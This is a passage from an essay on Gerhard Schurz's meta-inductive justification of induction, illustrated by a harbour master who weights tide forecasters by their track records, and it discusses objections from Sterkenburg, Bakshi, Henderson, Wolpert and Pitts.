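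No method has a record on the first day, so the weights are equal. The scores that day are 0.9, 1 and 0.5. For the second day, η is about 2.096, and the three exponentials are about 6.6, 8.1 and 2.9. Dividing each by their sum gives the weights in the second row. The oracle has the largest weight for the second day, but it is wrong on days 2 and 3. By day 4 its weight has fallen to 7 percent, and the harmonic forecaster's weight has risen to 78 percent.

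### How far behind she can fall

After three days the harmonic forecaster has a success rate of 0.87 and the harbour master has 0.61. She is bound to lose something while she finds out whom to trust. Schurz's theorem limits how much:

best success rate − her success rate ≤ 1.77 √(ln(m)/n)

For three methods and three days, the right-hand side is more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With four methods, it is about 0.21 after 100 days and 0.02 after 10,000 days, or 27 years. The number of methods matters much less than the number of days. Even with a million forecasters, the limit after 10,000 days would be only 0.07.

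These figures are for the worst possible sequence of tides, and she will usually do better. In the original log, the harmonic forecaster had 95 hits and the oracle 55. If she had used the exponential weights with those two, the oracle would have ended with less than a ten-thousandth of the weight.

A limit that holds after any number of days also helps with the short run, which was Reichenbach's main difficulty. Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that infinitely many versions of meta-induction share the long-run guarantee too, but that the short-run limit excludes those that start with arbitrary predictions.

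Pettigrew (2024), in *Review of Gerhard Schurz Optimality Justifications*, describes the result as a kind of dominance argument. In every possible world, combining the methods in this way is at least as good for long-run accuracy as using any one of them, and in some worlds it is better. So even someone with no idea which world she is in has a reason to combine them.

### Why she should not just copy the leader

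Copying whichever forecaster has the best record so far would be simpler. This often works, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose one forecaster says yes every day and another says no every day. The harbour master copies the one with more hits, or the yes-sayer when they are tied. The tides alternate between low and high, starting with low.

On day 1 the forecasters are level, so she says yes and is wrong. The no-sayer now leads, so on day 2 she says no and is wrong again. The forecasters are then level again, and the pattern repeats. Each forecaster is right half the time, but she is wrong every day. With exponential weights, her forecasts would have settled close to 0.5, and her success rate would have approached one half. If she noticed the pattern, she could add "the opposite of yesterday" to her list of methods, and it would soon have nearly all the weight.

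Using success rates as weights does not work either. Suppose one forecaster is always right and ten others are right half the time. The perfect forecaster's weight would stay at 1/6, and the harbour master's success rate would stay at about 0.58, however long the game went on.

The guarantee requires being able to give a forecast between yes and no. As Sterkenburg explains, nobody who has to answer yes or no can have such a guarantee, because the tide might always do the opposite of what she says. Schurz's solution is to use a group. If the weighted forecast is 0.7, seven out of ten people say yes and three say no, and the guarantee applies to their average success. This is little help to a captain with one ship. He can choose at random, sailing with a probability of 0.7, but then the guarantee covers only his expected success, and only if the tide does not depend on his choice. That is a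 safe assumption about tides, but it is still an assumption about the world.

### Good oracles and hopeless worlds

Schurz's theorem proves that someone who follows a successful oracle because of its record will do nearly as well as the oracle. Reichenbach had no proof of this. Suppose the tides follow no pattern and the oracle is right every day, while the harmonic forecaster can only forecast 0.5. With these two methods, the harbour master's success rate after 1,000 days will be at least 0.95. She needn't understand how the oracle makes its forecasts, but she must see them before the tide comes in.

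If the oracle is only guessing and the tides still follow no pattern, everyone will score about one half, including her. The theorem guarantees that she will do about as well as the best available method, which may not be good. Schurz agrees that nobody can prove in advance that any method is reliable.

Schurz therefore separates using a method from believing what it predicts. If the best forecaster is only slightly better than a coin, the harbour master should use his forecasts but suspend judgement about whether the tide will reach the mark. If she has to act, though, she will behave as if she had some view of how likely high water is, and Schurz argues that she should then adopt the combined forecast as her actual degree of belief. This seems reasonable for someone choosing between forecasts, but it gives her no evidence that the best one is accurate.

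Thorn and Psillos (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, report Tomoji Shogenji's complaint that the modest support meta-induction gives to inductive conclusions falls short of the confidence we place in them. For example, a pilot who says that the tide will certainly turn this evening means more than that his forecast comes from the best method available.

### From the best record to science

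The theorem doesn't favour science, so Schurz's case for science also needs his second step, the claim that object-induction has had the best record. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, observes that Schurz devotes less than two pages of his 372-page book on the subject to this step. Schurz says there that in many fields some inductive method has done significantly better than every non-inductive one, and that in no field has the reverse happened. This is a form of the comparison premise, so everything that makes it hard to compare science fairly with its rivals also makes Schurz's second step hard to establish.

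Sterkenburg adds that a slightly better record would not be enough. Suppose science had ten times the weight of each of 20 rivals. It would still have only a third of the total weight, so if all the rivals predicted the opposite, the combined forecast would be closer to theirs. Science's record justifies doing what science recommends only if it is so much better than the rivals' records that science has nearly all the weight. That is plausible for tides and eclipses, but less so for share prices.

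Leah Henderson, another philosopher of science, doubts that the justification for meta-induction extends to object-induction even then. Suppose the combined forecast and the harmonic forecast are almost identical today. That doesn't justify harmonic analysis as a method, since a tossed coin might also agree with the combined forecast today by accident. She also argues that meta-induction succeeds because methods such as harmonic analysis succeed, so their success should justify meta-induction rather than the reverse.

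Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, concedes that the principle Henderson attacks is too strong but replies that he needs only a much weaker one. He has a good case that the agreement here is no accident. The harbour master's forecast is close to the harmonic one because she gave the harmonic forecaster most of the weight based on his record, and the coin has no such record. Henderson is still right that the harbour master has a reason to follow his forecast but not yet a reason to think his method is sound, though the difference hardly matters for deciding whether to let a ship sail this afternoon.

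It matters more when we draw a conclusion about science in general. Bakshi asks how we can tell which methods count as object-induction. Defining it as whatever works in orderly fields does not help, because we want to know which methods in those fields deserve the credit. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggested borrowing an answer from John Norton, who compared inductive support to an arch. Norton thinks there is no general rule of induction, and facts about each subject determine which inferences are good in it.

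Bakshi objects that Norton ignores track records, so his view and meta-induction will sometimes disagree. When Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of radium chloride from that of barium chloride, she had good reasons based on what people knew about crystals. But her method did not yet have a better record than others, so meta-induction would not have selected it.

The harbour master can avoid this problem by giving weights to named forecasters. She doesn't have to decide whether the man with the tide tables is using induction, and she doesn't need the attribution premise. If the oracle's priest secretly starts using a tide table, she will do well to follow him for as long as he uses it. But she learns only whom to follow. Anyone who claims that her log supports scientific method still has to show that the method produced the correct forecasts.

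### Tomorrow and the years after

Sterkenburg argues that even a strong record justifies the harbour master in following science only for now. If the harmonic forecaster starts to fail next month, the weights will move to someone else. The argument therefore supports trusting the forecaster's next forecast, but not a permanent commitment to his method. Sterkenburg thinks this would still be an important result, since the practical question is usually what to do today.

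Schurz accepts part of this criticism. Any justification that depends on evidence can change when new evidence arrives, but this isn't considered a flaw in scientific theories. He gives more attention to the objection that she has reason to trust only the forecast for tomorrow, when she may need to know about next year.

He answers by playing the game over longer periods. The forecasters can predict the tide 50 days or ten years ahead. She does not have to wait ten years for the results, because they can also "predict" old tides from still older ones, as long as nobody used the answers to design the methods. The theorem applies to these games too.

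If the order of the days makes no difference to the combined forecasts, Schurz calls them exchangeable. Suppose the tide reached the mark on seven of the last ten days. Exchangeable forecasts give the same chance of high water for tomorrow as for the 500th day from now, and it doesn't matter which seven days were the high ones. He argues that she may believe in a stable chance of high water if three conditions hold:

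- The combined forecasts turn out to be roughly exchangeable in all the games.
- She has played enough games, with enough different sequences of tides, that nobody could have arranged this result artificially.
- The methods include some that would expose a change if there were one.

Suppose the chance of high water tends to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent after 50 days. A forecaster who projects the recent frequency will do well in games about tomorrow and badly in games about the distant future, while one who always predicts high water will do the reverse. The harbour master will weight them differently in the two games, so her forecasts for near and distant days will differ, and she will know not to assume that the chance is stable.

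This is a good answer to the charge that meta-induction can never look beyond tomorrow, but it has limits, which Schurz admits. A meta-inductivist can test forecasts only over periods for which she has evidence, so the method cannot support a law that holds for all time. Biologists who say that ravens are black may mean only for the next few thousand years, but chemists who say that salt dissolves in water mean that it always does. Schurz thinks that claims like the chemists' need inference to the best explanation, which he says is harder to justify than induction. The guarantee in the longer games is also still only that she can do nearly as well as the best long-range forecaster, who may be wrong about next year.

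### Rivals with the same record

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that past observations always fit more than one pattern. A second forecaster might have agreed with the harmonic forecaster every day so far, but follow a rule that gives the opposite forecast from tomorrow. Because their records are identical, so are their weights. If one forecasts 0.9 for tomorrow and the other 0.1, the harbour master's forecast is 0.5, and the log hasn't helped her predict what will happen.

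Bakshi uses such methods to argue that Schurz's second step fails even for the next prediction. The record supports object-induction and its odd rivals equally. Schurz has suggested excluding the rivals because they are more complicated. Bakshi replies that this assumes a complicated rule will not turn out to be correct. The argument was supposed to work without such assumptions about the future.

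*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) had discussed the same problem in reply to Shogenji. Schurz says he was comparing science with methods people have actually used, such as astrology, and that nobody has ever used one of Goodman's. He also gives a theorem about Goodman's methods that just switch between ordinary methods at certain dates. The harbour master can do almost as well as such a method by tracking the ordinary ones, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of days. So if the harmonic forecaster began to fail and his opposite began to succeed, she would soon catch up.

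But she would catch up only after the switch, and Bakshi's problem is about what to say before it. Shogenji hoped to solve this problem by counting rivals. For each future day there is one rival that switches on that day, so only one of them disagrees with the harmonic forecaster about tomorrow. Schurz answers that methods can switch more than once. If we allow every possible pattern of switches, half of the methods predict yes for tomorrow and half predict no.

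His bound shows why she cannot simply include every rival method. To cover every possible sequence of yes-or-no forecasts for n days, she would need 2ⁿ methods. Since ln(2ⁿ)/n is always about 0.69, the bound on her shortfall would be about 1.47 however long she played. A shortfall can never be more than 1, so the theorem is useful only if she leaves out nearly all possible methods.

The same arithmetic applies to another of Sterkenburg's worries, that people keep inventing new methods. Schurz has proved that his result still holds for a growing pool if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Adding one forecaster a day would meet this condition. With 10,000 methods after 10,000 days, the formula for a fixed pool gives a limit of only 0.05. A pool that doubled every day would grow too fast. In practice people can consult only so many forecasters, so they will always have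 a short list. The theorem does not determine which methods should be on it, and Bakshi seems right that track records cannot settle this when they are the same.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the machine learning theorist David Wolpert seem to contradict Schurz's theorem. They imply that no method of prediction is better than any other on average over all possible worlds.

For example, over three days there are eight possible sequences of high and low water. Whatever a forecaster predicts for the first day, he is right in four of them. On each later day, once he has seen the earlier tides, his prediction is right in half of the sequences still possible. If we count all eight sequences equally, every forecaster who cannot see the future, including the counter-inductivist, averages 1.5 correct predictions out of 3.

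Both results are true. In most long sequences with no pattern, no method on a short list scores much above one half, so the harbour master can easily do nearly as well as the best of them. In the rarer sequences where some method does very well, she does well too. Compared with any single forecaster, she does much better in some sequences and slightly worse in many others, and their averages over all sequences are equal.

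Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that this is a real advantage. He says his theorems compare methods in isolation, while meta-induction exploits how the errors of different methods are related. He counts it as one of many "free lunches" that his theorems allow.

Schurz and Wolpert disagree about what the average means. Schurz objects that counting all sequences equally amounts to assuming that nobody can learn from experience, since even after a hundred high tides in a row, the chance of another would be fifty-fifty. He also argues, as Thorn and Psillos explain, that this way of averaging gives zero probability to the endless sequences in which induction does better than its competitors. Wolpert answers that his results do not depend on counting all sequences equally. Roughly speaking, for any two methods, as many ways of assigning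 probabilities to worlds favour one as favour the other. Schurz thinks this brings back the same assumption, because it still treats all the possibilities equally.

Schurz seems right that we have no obligation to treat all possible worlds equally. He has no argument for treating them unequally either, but he doesn't need one for his theorem, because it holds in each world separately. The harbour master therefore can't use it to work out whether she is likely to be in a world where forecasting works.

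### Whose records to believe

Meta-induction starts from the track records of different methods, so everyone has to agree on what those records are. Pitts, who thinks Schurz has largely solved the problem of the short run, argues that the real disputes begin over these records. Hardly anyone rejects induction completely. Religious believers and people who consult clairvoyants rely on it nearly all the time, and they think their occasional exceptions have turned out well.

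Believers in oracles and divination have often reasoned from track records. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia tested several oracles by sending messengers to ask what he was doing on the hundredth day. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron. The priestess at Delphi apparently answered correctly, so he trusted her to advise him on whether to attack Persia. Pitts also describes how the Stoic philosophers defended divination. In a dialogue by Cicero, one speaker argues that Delphi would never have received so many gifts if people had not found its prophecies to be true, and that its fame declined when they stopped being true.

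A historian may reply that these stories are too improbable to believe. Pitts answers that they are improbable only if nature is uniform, and someone who still needs to justify induction cannot assume that it is. If we use induction to conclude that the oracles' successes did not happen, and so remove them from the record, induction will naturally have the best record.

Schurz denies that he rejects the reports for this reason. He asks for several independent witnesses who describe what they saw in terms everyone can understand. He knows of no miracle that meets this standard, and adds that the miracles reported by the world's religions cannot all be genuine. He agrees that Croesus's test would count in favour of Delphi if it happened as Herodotus tells it.

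The demand for independent witnesses is fair, and people who believe in oracles make it too when they suspect fraud. But Schurz also argues that a report of a miracle is unlikely to be true because most such reports have proved false. This is an ordinary induction from past reports to a new one, and he can defend it by the record of similar inferences if people agree about that record. They agree about the record in the harbour, because the priest watched the same tides and can read the same log, but they agree much less about what happened at Delphi.

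Rare exceptions are a problem even with perfect records. Suppose a clairvoyant agrees with the harmonic forecaster on all but three of 10,000 days, and on those three she is right and he is wrong. Her success rate is 0.0003 higher than his. The theorem allows a shortfall many times larger than that, so it would still hold if the harbour master got all three days wrong.

### What the harbour master still has to choose

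Those three days might be the ones on which a ship would have been lost. Whether that matters more than a few wasted tides depends on the loss function, which so far has treated all errors alike. Suppose again that the harmonic forecaster's five errors were groundings and the oracle's 45 errors were delays. If the harbour master counts each grounding as a loss of 1 and each delay as 0.05, the harmonic forecaster's total loss is 5 and the oracle's is 2.25. The theorem still applies, but the weights now favour the oracle.

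She can't use meta-induction to choose between the two loss functions, because she needs one before she can calculate any method's record. So she still needs the yardstick premise.

She also has to choose whom to ask. The theorem compares her only with the methods whose forecasts she can see, so if the port bans oracles, it doesn't guarantee that she will do nearly as well as they would have. But it gives her little reason to ban them. Adding a fifth forecaster to the four she already follows raises the limit on her shortfall after 10,000 days only from 0.021 to 0.022, and if the fifth is worthless, he will soon have almost no weight. An old fisherman who claims to know the tides is therefore worth including, as long as he gives his forecasts in advance and lets her write them down. If nobody recorded what fishermen said in the past, she can't know whether they would have beaten the tide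 tables.
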